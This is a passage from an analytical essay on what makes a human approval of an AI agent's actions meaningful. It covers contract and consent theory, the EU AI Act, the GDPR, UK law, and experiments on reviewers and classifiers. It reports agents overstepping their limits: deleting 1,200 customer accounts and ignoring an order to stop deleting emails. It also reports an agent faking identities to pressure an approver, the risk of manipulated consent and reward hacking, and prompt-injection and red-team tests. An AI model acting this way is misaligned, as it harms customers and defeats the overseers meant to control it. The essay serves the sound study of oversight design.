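Her June instruction authorised deleting only test accounts. If the script had deleted nothing else, that instruction would have covered what it did, and the Python rule would only have spared her a prompt. Neither permission covered the 1,200 customers. The database provider may still be entitled to treat the command as genuine because it came with the company's credentials.

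Broad consent leads to the same conclusion. "Python scripts" names a tool but gives almost no information about the possible consequences, much as a biobank would tell donors very little by promising to use only microscopes. Permission to run scripts that read the usage tables would have described a real category of actions, one that clearly excludes deleting customers.

Being careless about what an agent can do is not the same as deciding that it may do it. The agent's supplier could object that an experienced engineer knows what Python can do, and that if she wrote a rule for every Python command, nobody else should have to guess at a narrower one. The supplier could also cite *Williams*, where the court accepted that someone who signs without knowing all the terms ordinarily takes the risk that they are one-sided. These are good reasons to hold the engineer partly responsible for the loss,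 and her employer could fairly criticise her for leaving the rule in place.

The answer would change if she had written in June that the agent could run any Python script against the live database that week, including scripts that delete customer accounts, and had understood what that meant. The permission would then cover the deletion if she had the authority to grant it, which her employer may never have given her. Even then, if the agent knew that some of the accounts belonged to real customers, it should have stopped and asked, because she had told it to remove test accounts.

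## What does the law on AI require of a human sign-off?

Contract and agency law apply to an overseer's approval only by analogy, but the European Union and Britain have rules written for human review of automated systems. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates how companies design a system and whom they choose to oversee it. Data protection law focuses more on the decision itself and can treat a rubber-stamped decision as one that no human made, though neither law provides that a careless approval is void.

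Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to assess loan applications from individuals. Whenever the agent gives an applicant a poor score, it sends a loan officer a request to approve a refusal. She approves sixty refusals in ten minutes.

### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are regulated products or their safety components, such as AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Others have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

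The loan agent is high-risk because its purpose is to judge whether individuals are creditworthy. The agent that deleted a column from the billing database almost certainly isn't, because maintaining billing records is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act's oversight duties therefore wouldn't apply to that deletion, however much damage it did.

A company can't avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. A provider, the company that develops the system, can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. But it can't exempt a system that profiles people, as the loan agent does. The Commission would also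 assess linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so splitting the loan agent into several modules wouldn't avoid the duties.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in the exemption. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, and a system meant only to support human judgment may still sway it. If a provider exempts such a system, Article 14's safeguards against over-reliance no longer apply.

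### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26, which contain the main oversight duties, do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies them from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Annex III duties were originally due on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

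Systems already on the market when the duties begin will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a provider first sells a loan agent in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it, private banks could keep using it without these duties applying.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists five things an overseer must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article in full.

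| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the agent is less reliable for self-employed applicants. |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may accept its recommendations too readily. |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 40 is a probability or a ranking. |
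| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | She can grant a loan that the agent wants to refuse. |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt the agent without leaving applications half processed. |

Most of these abilities concern the system in general. The loan officer could have all five and still not learn that one applicant's income record was out of date, just as the billing engineer didn't learn about the failed backup.

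Article 14 also requires only that the overseer be able to do these things. A provider could therefore argue that it has done its duty if the loan officer can override the agent, even if she never considers doing so. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this argument because the article requires oversight to be effective. They read it as requiring providers to check that their measures work, so a warning about automation bias in the user manual wouldn't be enough.

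The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

### The person assigned under Article 26

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The July 2026 text in *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the Digital Omnibus did not change this wording.

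The bank would break this rule if it gave the job to a trainee who wasn't allowed to grant a loan against the agent's advice. Support presumably includes enough time, though Article 26 sets no minimum. An officer who has to handle a refusal every ten seconds is unlikely to have enough.

The rule for other staff is much weaker. Since the Digital Omnibus, employers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

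Deployers must also monitor the system, keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a system listed in Annex III helps make decisions about them. They may organise the oversight work as they like.

### Token review under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

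Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a company can't avoid it by paying someone to click "approve", according to the European data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018). A person who routinely applies automated results without any real influence on them does not count. For the review to be meaningful, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The loan officer may have the authority and competence, but she can't have considered all the relevant data in ten seconds.

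The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would escape Article 22, and the lender might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

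Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. A bank could therefore comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

It is unclear how far this reasoning extends. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, so courts that looked only at how often the outcome follows the score could treat a diligent officer's decisions as if no human had reviewed them. The test in the 2018 guidelines is better because it depends on what the reviewer considered.

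### The British version

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

The 2025 Act also makes automated decisions easier to justify. Companies can generally make them if they tell the person about the decision, let her comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention when she asks. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

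The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* before the 2025 Act. The guidance says that for a review to be meaningful, reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority to depart from the recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

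A British bank has less reason than an EU bank to pretend that a human decided, because it can admit that the agent decides and offer the safeguards. An EU bank that does this also needs one of the exceptions in Article 22.

### What the rules test

Each rule asks something different about the same sixty refusals.

| Rule | What it mainly tests | Question about the loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's design | Could she understand and override the agent? |
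| AI Act, Article 26 | The person's position and working conditions | Did the bank assign someone competent, and support her? |
| GDPR, Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | The person's powers and her part in the decision | Did she consider the data and influence the result? |
| *SCHUFA* | How much the outcome depended on the score | Did a poor score almost always lead to refusal? |
| UK 2025 Act | Human involvement in the decision | Was her involvement meaningful? |

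If a well-trained officer with an excellent interface and plenty of time approves refusals without looking at them, the provider and the bank could still satisfy the AI Act, but the refusals would count as automated under data protection law. An untrained officer who studies an application carefully and reaches her own conclusion would have real involvement in that decision, even though the bank broke Article 26 by assigning her.

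### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies make matters worse because officials can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the human reviewer, and blame that reviewer when the algorithm fails. Green would instead require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

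The low catch rates in experiments with AI agents support the first part of this argument. Gaube and colleagues also accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, which makes people responsible for harm they can't prevent. But they think oversight can work if organisations divide it into layers. The loan officer would review individual cases, while developers watched for patterns across thousands of them and compliance staff enforced the rules. A developer might notice that refusals of self-employed applicants had doubled, which the officer could hardly see while reviewing one application at a time.

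The AI Act also addresses part of Green's objection. Human review doesn't exempt a system from the Act, and providers have separate duties on matters such as accuracy, data quality and risk management. But a bank with no evidence that its officers catch mistakes can still cite their approvals in its defence. Requiring evidence before deployment, as Green demands, would address this problem and fits Article 14's requirement that oversight be effective.

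### Can a law require awareness of bias?

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it puts the duty in the right place, because the provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. They suggest reading Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty. They also want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research, so that companies have to keep up with what is known to reduce the bias.

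Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since an officer can know about it and still be too rushed to resist it. An officer who is too suspicious may override sound recommendations, which could lose the bank money and leave some applicants with loans they can't repay. Laux and Ruschemeier think the legislators may have chosen to tolerate such errors to keep humans in charge of decisions.

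It is also hard to prove that bias affected a particular decision. One wrong approval could have many causes, and people may disagree about whether it was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%, but the employer may still consider the selection fair. A reviewer who accepted it might have been biased or might have agreed that it was fair.

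They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review, including when each decision was made. Such evidence would be more useful for a series of decisions than for a single one. An officer might properly refuse one obviously fraudulent application in ten seconds, but could hardly decide sixty ordinary ones in a row properly at that speed.

### Checklists and experiments

Regulators could test compliance with a checklist that asks, for example, whether the overseer has had training, has heard about automation bias and has a stop button. The checklist would be easy to apply, and the loan officer could pass every item, but Langer and colleagues warn that with this approach regulators may assume oversight is effective without showing that it is.

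The alternative is to observe whether overseers detect and correct errors. Langer and colleagues favour combining the two, such as by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. But experiments need expert staff, and their results may not carry over to another workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them, or whether a software update or a change of personnel should trigger a new one. Small companies would find such testing especially hard. But without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available.

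Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, similarly argues that Article 14 requires an ability, but regulators can observe only procedures, such as whether someone received training. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians used AI to help diagnose knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with the AI's help. The clinicians were qualified and doing their own job, so they would probably have passed a check of their credentials.

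Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, thinks contracts could fill the gap. A provider would promise to pay if its human backup failed, which would be expensive for a provider whose reviewers check nothing. But the customer would have to prove the failure, and courts may refuse to enforce a payment far above the actual loss.

### What happens after a defective approval

Once the AI Act's duties apply, a provider or deployer that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). The fine is for poor design or a poor choice of overseer. Articles 14 and 26 don't reverse the loan refusal, and even the rule requiring two people to verify a biometric match doesn't specify what happens to an action taken without them.

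Article 26 is more explicit about police searches for a suspect in recorded footage. Officers who use a high-risk system for this generally need authorisation from a court or similar authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to the search. This rule does not address approval that was given carelessly.

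Data protection law comes closest to treating a particular approval as invalid. If the loan officer gave the case only a token review, the law treats the bank's refusal as automated. In the EU, that refusal is unlawful unless an exception applies, and the applicant can seek compensation. Regulators can also fine the bank up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. In Britain, the refusal may be lawful if the bank provided the required safeguards. Where the applicant has a right to human intervention, someone must review her case properly, but this doesn't entitle her to the loan.

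These rules would hardly affect the billing engineer's approval. Deleting a column from every customer's record is not a decision about a particular person of the kind Article 22 covers. The GDPR also requires companies to protect personal data, including by being able to restore it after a technical incident where appropriate. Her employer might therefore be in breach because the backup failed, however carefully she had considered the request.

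## Is consent the right model for oversight?

The test in contract law and medical ethics is whether a person really agreed, while the test in the AI Act is mostly whether she was able to catch mistakes. These tests can give different results for the same approval because they are based on different views of what approval is for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles for a person in an automated system, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting dignity and being accountable. For approval requests, the main possible roles are authorising the action, detecting danger, and establishing who controls the action and answers for it.

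### Approval as consent

On the consent account, an overseer's approval changes what the agent may do. It isn't a prediction that the action is safe, so a better predictor can't simply take her place. A neighbour may know better than a homeowner what would suit her garden, but he still needs her permission to dig it up.

Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, reports that philosophers most often explain the power of consent by its value to the autonomy of the person who holds it. This explains why approval can be invalid because of how it was obtained. An agent that conceals a failed backup when it requests approval for a deletion takes part of the decision away from the overseer, even if the deletion does no harm. The value of autonomy also explains why an overseer may knowingly accept a risk that a more cautious person would refuse.

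People do seem to want this power. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked to take actions beyond its task, they approved 133 of 199 requests. All 31 who were asked let it phone the airport, and 17 of 23 let it read private messages. Yan counts these approvals as failures of protection, but on the consent account, many of them may be valid.

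### Approval as detection

On the detection account, the overseer is one of several checks on dangerous requests. Her performance is measured by how many dangerous requests she stops, how many safe ones she wrongly refuses, and whether she catches the dangers that other checks miss. Her reasons for approving a request don't matter in themselves. This account reflects the interests of the customers, who want to keep their records and gain nothing from an engineer's careful deliberation if the records are lost.

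It also allows an employer to estimate what a human reviewer adds. Let *p* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *m* the share of those that a classifier misses, and *c* the share of the missed ones that a person catches. Asking her about every request then prevents *p* × *m* × *c* dangerous actions per request. If 1% of requests are dangerous and people and software perform as they did in Anthropic's experiment, this gives:

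0.01 × (116 / 1,053) × (6 / 116) ≈ 0.000057

That is one extra dangerous action prevented for every 17,550 requests. If she spent about 16 seconds on each request, as people typically did on a conventional prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, preventing that one action would take her roughly 80 hours. That is far too long to spend saving a test file, but it might be worth spending to save a company's billing records. The calculation therefore supports asking people about a few potentially disastrous actions rather than about everything.

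*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if human approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy than its configuration or the company's policy suggests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, and basing human intervention on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. This makes sense if approval is a check, but on the consent account, a good record doesn't give an agent permission.

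### Approval as control and accountability

On the accountability view, approval matters because it connects the action to people who control it and can answer for it. The most developed version of this view comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

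A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would change accordingly. A system can get good results without meeting this condition. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an agent that deletes every column labelled "unused" may do well for months, but it is tracking the label rather than the engineer's reason for deleting the column, which is that nobody needs the data.

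The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it might affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail when the knowledge and the responsibility belong to different people. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

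Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but may lack the information or the options to control anything. People can also exercise control well before the action. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink, even if he could no longer drive safely when it happened. By the same reasoning, if the billing engineer could no longer judge requests properly by the sixtieth, whoever decided that one person should handle so many may be responsible.

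The tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons count. A system can also be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes what can happen when people have responsibility without control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error because operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had tolerated a recurring fault in the pipes.

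Operators did make serious mistakes at Three Mile Island. Elish doesn't deny this, but objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation. Elish also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on them and had already blamed the manufacturer. The operators' only sign of the malfunction was patients' reports of pain.

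A few accidents can't show how often operators take unfair blame. But an overseer who approves an agent's requests is at high risk of it, because the log records her approval and may omit what she couldn't see. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against putting human experts into chains of AI agents merely to absorb liability.

One way to reduce this danger is to separate answering for an action from deserving blame for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) considers someone who sets rules for an agent in advance and reviews its work afterwards. If the agent causes harm of a kind that her role requires her to guard against, the people affected can demand an explanation from her even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify what happened nor offer an excuse.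 The agent's supplier may also owe a full explanation, since one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. This is fairer than looking for a single culprit, but it depends on employers and the public remembering the distinction after an accident, which Elish's cases suggest they often don't.

### Where the comparison with consent breaks down

A patient may refuse an operation for a poor reason or for none, because the decision is about her own body. An overseer has duties to other people, so she may not refuse an urgent security fix because she dislikes the colleague who requested it, or approve a deletion because she enjoys taking risks. In this respect, she is more like a trustee, who must manage property for somebody else's benefit.

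The people affected by an overseer's approval usually haven't agreed to anything. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of whose consent covers an agent's effects on bystanders who never interacted with it. An engineer who approves a request involving 1,200 customers' records can't consent for those customers. At most, she exercises whatever powers her employer already has over the records.

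Timing also matters more for approvals than for most contracts. A court can often reverse a sale, but a deleted record may be gone for good, and other companies may already have stored data that an agent passed on. Finding the approval invalid at that point can help settle blame and compensation, but it can't protect the records. An employer therefore has to look for defects in an approval before the agent acts, while a court can usually wait for a complaint.

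The most important difference is whom the rules protect. Undue influence and unconscionability protect the weaker party for her own sake, so the law generally lets her decide whether to cancel the bargain or keep it. An overseer shouldn't have that choice, because oversight rules protect the people her approval affects. An engineer who approved a deletion carelessly might stand by it to protect her job, while the customers would want the company to disown it.

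The accountability account handles this better because it gives rights to the people affected. Baum and colleagues use the example of a research leader whose AI agent declines so many meetings that a student loses her supervision. The leader may be happy with the agent, but the student can still demand an explanation.

The conditions for valid consent are still useful. An overseer who is uninformed, exhausted or entirely dependent on the agent is likely to decide badly and is a poor check on the agent. But she can't waive these conditions, as a patient sometimes can, because here they protect customers.

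### When the agent is much more capable than the overseer

The legal remedies for undue influence assume that an outsider can restore a person's independence. In the 2024 post *Consent across power differentials*, Ramana Kumar asks how someone with great power over another person can respect that person's wishes when the powerful party can manipulate any sign of agreement, even inadvertently. This problem may remain even if an outsider can restore the person's independence.

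Kumar gives the example of a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each setting. If the babysitter takes the child to the park, the child will want the swings. The babysitter is sincere in asking "What would you like to do?" but largely determined the answer by choosing the park. This kind of power can come from intelligence, speed or knowledge as well as from physical force.

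An overseer's power to refuse would give her little control over an agent that could predict which wording, time of day and order of requests would lead her to say yes. The agent would effectively be making the decision.

The agent wouldn't need to intend this, because training can favour whatever wins approval. *When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment* makes a similar argument about using language models to help review research ethics. Human reviewers are supposed to correct the model, but their feedback can encourage sycophancy and reward hacking, in which a model earns good ratings without doing what the ratings are meant to reward. The paper explains how this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

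Instructing the agent not to influence the overseer may not help. A reply to *Consent across power differentials* observes that powerful people struggle to avoid sycophants even when they want to, because not seeming sycophantic becomes one more demand for the sycophants to satisfy. An agent trained to write neutral requests might likewise learn to write persuasive requests that look neutral.

Independent advice helps as long as the adviser is harder to influence than the overseer. The solicitors in *Etridge* could protect wives partly because a husband had no special ability to influence a solicitor. A far more capable AI agent might describe its request in a way that satisfies both the overseer and her adviser. The adviser's value then depends on having information the agent doesn't control.

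Time to reconsider is a good remedy for haste and tiredness, but an agent that can predict what an overseer will say today may also be able to predict what she will say tomorrow. In the coin-flip trial, even an analyst who had prepared a plan at length gave up parts of it. A delay is much more useful if the overseer spends it finding something out, such as whether the backup worked, than if she just rereads the request.

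Kumar puts particular weight on being able to change one's mind, since people often realise things later that they couldn't have anticipated. An agent can't shape the consequences of an action as easily as it can shape first impressions, so an overseer who can withdraw approval may be able to correct a mistaken yes after seeing the results. This works for a standing permission or a gradual change, but not if the action is irreversible or if the agent also writes the reports that would tell the overseer something had gone wrong.

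None of these remedies fully answers Kumar, because each still relies on a person's agreement, which a sufficiently capable agent could shape. Kumar tentatively suggests that the only real solution may be to remove power differences as far as possible and decide jointly. A reply to *Consent across power differentials* objects that removing the difference can mean abandoning a duty of care, and that a babysitter can't become the child's equal.

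A company has more freedom to restrict software. It can limit how much and how fast an agent writes, which was enough to remove AI's persuasive advantage over elite debaters. Such limits wouldn't remove an advantage in knowledge or prediction, but a company can also restrict which systems the agent can reach, which limits the damage from an approval obtained by manipulation. This protection is valuable because it doesn't depend on the overseer's judgment.

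Another commenter argues that consent assumes each person is the best judge of her own well-being, so a superintelligence that had her interests at heart should sometimes steer her away from dangers she can't understand. Kumar is wary of this because it invites paternalism. But the billing engineer is judging risks to customers' records, not her own well-being. If an agent could reliably protect those records better than she could, her knowledge of herself would be no reason to keep asking for her approval. The remaining reason would be that the company and its customers, not the agent, are entitled to decide which risks to take with the records.

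### Cases that divide the three accounts

| Case | Consent | Detection | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful, well-informed overseer misses a danger | Valid approval | A missed danger | She owes an explanation but may deserve no blame |
| A careless overseer approves an action that proves harmless | Defective approval | A correct result that shows no skill | She was careless, though nobody suffered |
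| A classifier catches more dangers than people do | It needs authority from a person | Use the classifier | Acceptable if someone understands it and answers for it |

Suppose the billing engineer had confirmed that a backup worked, rehearsed the deletion on a copy of the database, and approved it knowing that the live system might behave differently. It did, and the deletion corrupted a month of invoices. She still authorised the deletion, because she knew about that uncertainty and accepted it. Her check missed the problem, and if rehearsals keep missing others like it, the company should change the procedure. These judgements are compatible, but an employer would be wrong to infer one from another, for example by arguing that she can't really have approved the deletion because it turned out badly.

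The careless overseer is a harder case for the detection account than it first appears. If 1% of requests are dangerous, someone who approves everything is right 99 times out of 100 but catches none of the dangerous ones. A sensible version of the account must therefore use her catch rate as the test, not whether this particular approval was correct. Her approval is then worthless as a safeguard, as it is on the consent account, but the detection account gives no reason to object to the action itself. That seems right for a routine test run. But if the action was a payment of €50,000 that happened to be owed, the company would still want to know that nobody had decided to make it, because next time the money might not be owed.

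### Should a classifier replace the approver?

Software outperformed people by a wide margin in Anthropic's experiment. Developers can also test and correct it, and no employer can improve its engineers' attention as quickly or measure the improvement as precisely. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier for two weeks and told Anthropic which attacks had succeeded. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tried new attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

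Another result is only weak evidence that the classifier works. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models running in auto mode by hiding instructions in the material they read. None succeeded, but even without permission checks, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent. The same tests give better evidence for OpenAI's automatic review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when it had full access and 6% of the time when another model reviewed its actions.

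Yan's experiment shows how people's decisions can weaken the protection that a good classifier provides. In one group of 44 participants, a model reviewed the assistant's 18 actions, let 8 proceed and referred 10 to the user, including all 7 that went beyond the task. The participants approved 46% of those seven. Blocking every referred action would have stopped all seven, along with 3 of the 11 actions that the task required. On the detection account, the participants made protection worse but saved some useful work. On the consent account, it was right to refer the actions to the user, because software should not stop a traveller from buying a lounge pass that she wants with her own money.

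This suggests dividing decisions according to what is uncertain. If the question is whether a command is dangerous, the better detector should decide, and for ordinary commands that is increasingly the classifier. If the question is what the user wants, or how much risk a company is willing to take with its customers' data, someone with authority has to decide, even if the classifier has a low error rate. That person can decide in advance by setting rules for the classifier to apply.

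Relying on one classifier for everything is also risky in practice. An engineer's lapse usually affects a single request, while a flaw in a popular classifier exists at every company that uses it, and an attacker who finds it can exploit it repeatedly. People miss more than classifiers do, but they don't all miss the same things for the same reason, which is a good reason to keep human review for high-stakes changes, as Anthropic advises.

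The people who build and install a classifier can answer for its mistakes, so the classifier's own inability to do so isn't a decisive objection to using it. The danger is the gap in responsibility that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. A developer may know that its classifier misses some dangerous commands and expect customers to review serious commands themselves, while the customer's managers believe the classifier catches everything. To meet the tracing condition, the customer needs someone who knows what the classifier misses, has the power to restrict it, and accepts that others may hold her responsible for the choice.

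Companies may be tempted to keep a person in place just to confirm what the software recommends. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested a similar arrangement with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action. Some could choose from all six actions, while for others an AI system had disabled all but four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action, but doing so could not resolve the emergency. In the final emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

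In this experiment, the software improved safety only when it left people without a meaningful choice. Participants with only one available action made better decisions, which is unsurprising because that action was always correct until the last emergency. They also felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups. Those with two or four actions felt about as responsible as those with all six, but were no more accurate.

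Feeling responsible is different from being responsible, and no drones really crashed. But if a prompt offers only "approve", or adds only a refusal that leaves the work stalled, the engineer is in much the same position as the participants who had only one action available. If the classifier is good enough to decide, the company should let it decide and hold the people who deployed it accountable. If a human decision is still needed, the engineer must have another option, such as a safer version of the change or a delay until morning.

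## What tests should an approval pass, and how can they be checked?

A company that keeps a person in charge of some decisions needs a way to tell whether it can rely on her approvals. The six criteria in the table are a synthesis of medical, legal and experimental work on consent and oversight, not an adopted standard. Each has a checkable sign, but a company could meet each one on paper while its approvals remained worthless.

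| Criterion | Observable sign | Measure that would secure it | Met on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over the matter | The employer's rules let her approve this kind of action | Software checks those rules before it shows her the request | Everyone has an administrator's account |
| Ability to decide this request now | She can say what the action does and how badly it could go | Questions before serious actions, and limits on workload | She passed a course in January |
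| Material information from a source other than the agent alone | The saved screen includes facts that the software looked up itself | Direct checks of backups, files and recipients | The screen links to a log that nobody opens |
| Judgment not displaced by pressure or unexamined trust | She sometimes disagrees, and looks harder when the stakes rise | Her own view first, test requests, an independent colleague | She ticks "I have reviewed this independently" |
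| A real option to refuse | People do refuse, and their work continues | A safer alternative beside "approve", and no speed targets | A refuse button that nobody dares to use |
| Defined scope and expiry | The record names the exact action, its target and an end time | Software blocks anything that differs from what she approved | She approves "database maintenance" for a year |

Authority depends partly on the overseer's interests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. This would exclude an engineer whose bonus depends on finishing the job that night.

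The signs of independent judgment are the hardest to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether an overseer's review time falls while her approval rate stays the same, and whether she asks for more information about riskier actions. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which an employer could reuse to judge her performance. Staff who know the company measures review time can also wait before they click.

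An AI agent can pressure an overseer by faking support from other people. During the UK AI Security Institute's test, the agent that tried to get malicious code approved created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer, according to Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). A second opinion should therefore count only if the company knows who gave it.

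The option to refuse is more useful if the overseer can also change the request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes two modes in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One takes a simple yes or no, and the other lets a person change the action's details before it runs. The billing engineer could have used the second mode to require a working backup.

Software can secure scope more completely than any other criterion. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture for people who build their own agent systems, explains how. The agent prepares the exact action without running it. The software then computes a fingerprint of the action, a short code that changes if any detail changes, and ties the approval to that fingerprint. In the lecture's example, the approval works once and expires after 15 minutes. Immediately before the action runs, the software rechecks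 that the facts the person relied on are still true. If they aren't, it stops and prepares a new request.

An instruction to the agent is a poor substitute for this kind of enforcement. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) points out that the software around a coding agent enforces some approval checkpoints, while others exist only as instructions to the agent. Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox even though she had told it to "confirm before acting", and didn't stop when she told it to.

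### Measures tested with AI agents

Giving reviewers more facts is among the best-supported measures. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, adding only the exact details of the action to a conventional prompt cut approvals of malicious requests from 55.0% to 43.3%, and adding the history cut them further. Comprehension scores rose from 57.1% with the conventional prompt to 81.7% with the fullest one, but participants' workload ratings also rose, from 27.3 to 43.0. When a violation depended on several linked steps, participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either the fullest prompt or a plain log.

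Hossain and colleagues also tested the software behind the prompt without a human reviewer. It traced where each file came from and blocked any action that broke the user's restrictions or that it couldn't assess. Two small language models were each tested in 120 runs that contained an attack. Blocking reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. With blocking, each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. In these runs, the software had complete records, which a real company may not have. It missed more violations when some records were absent.

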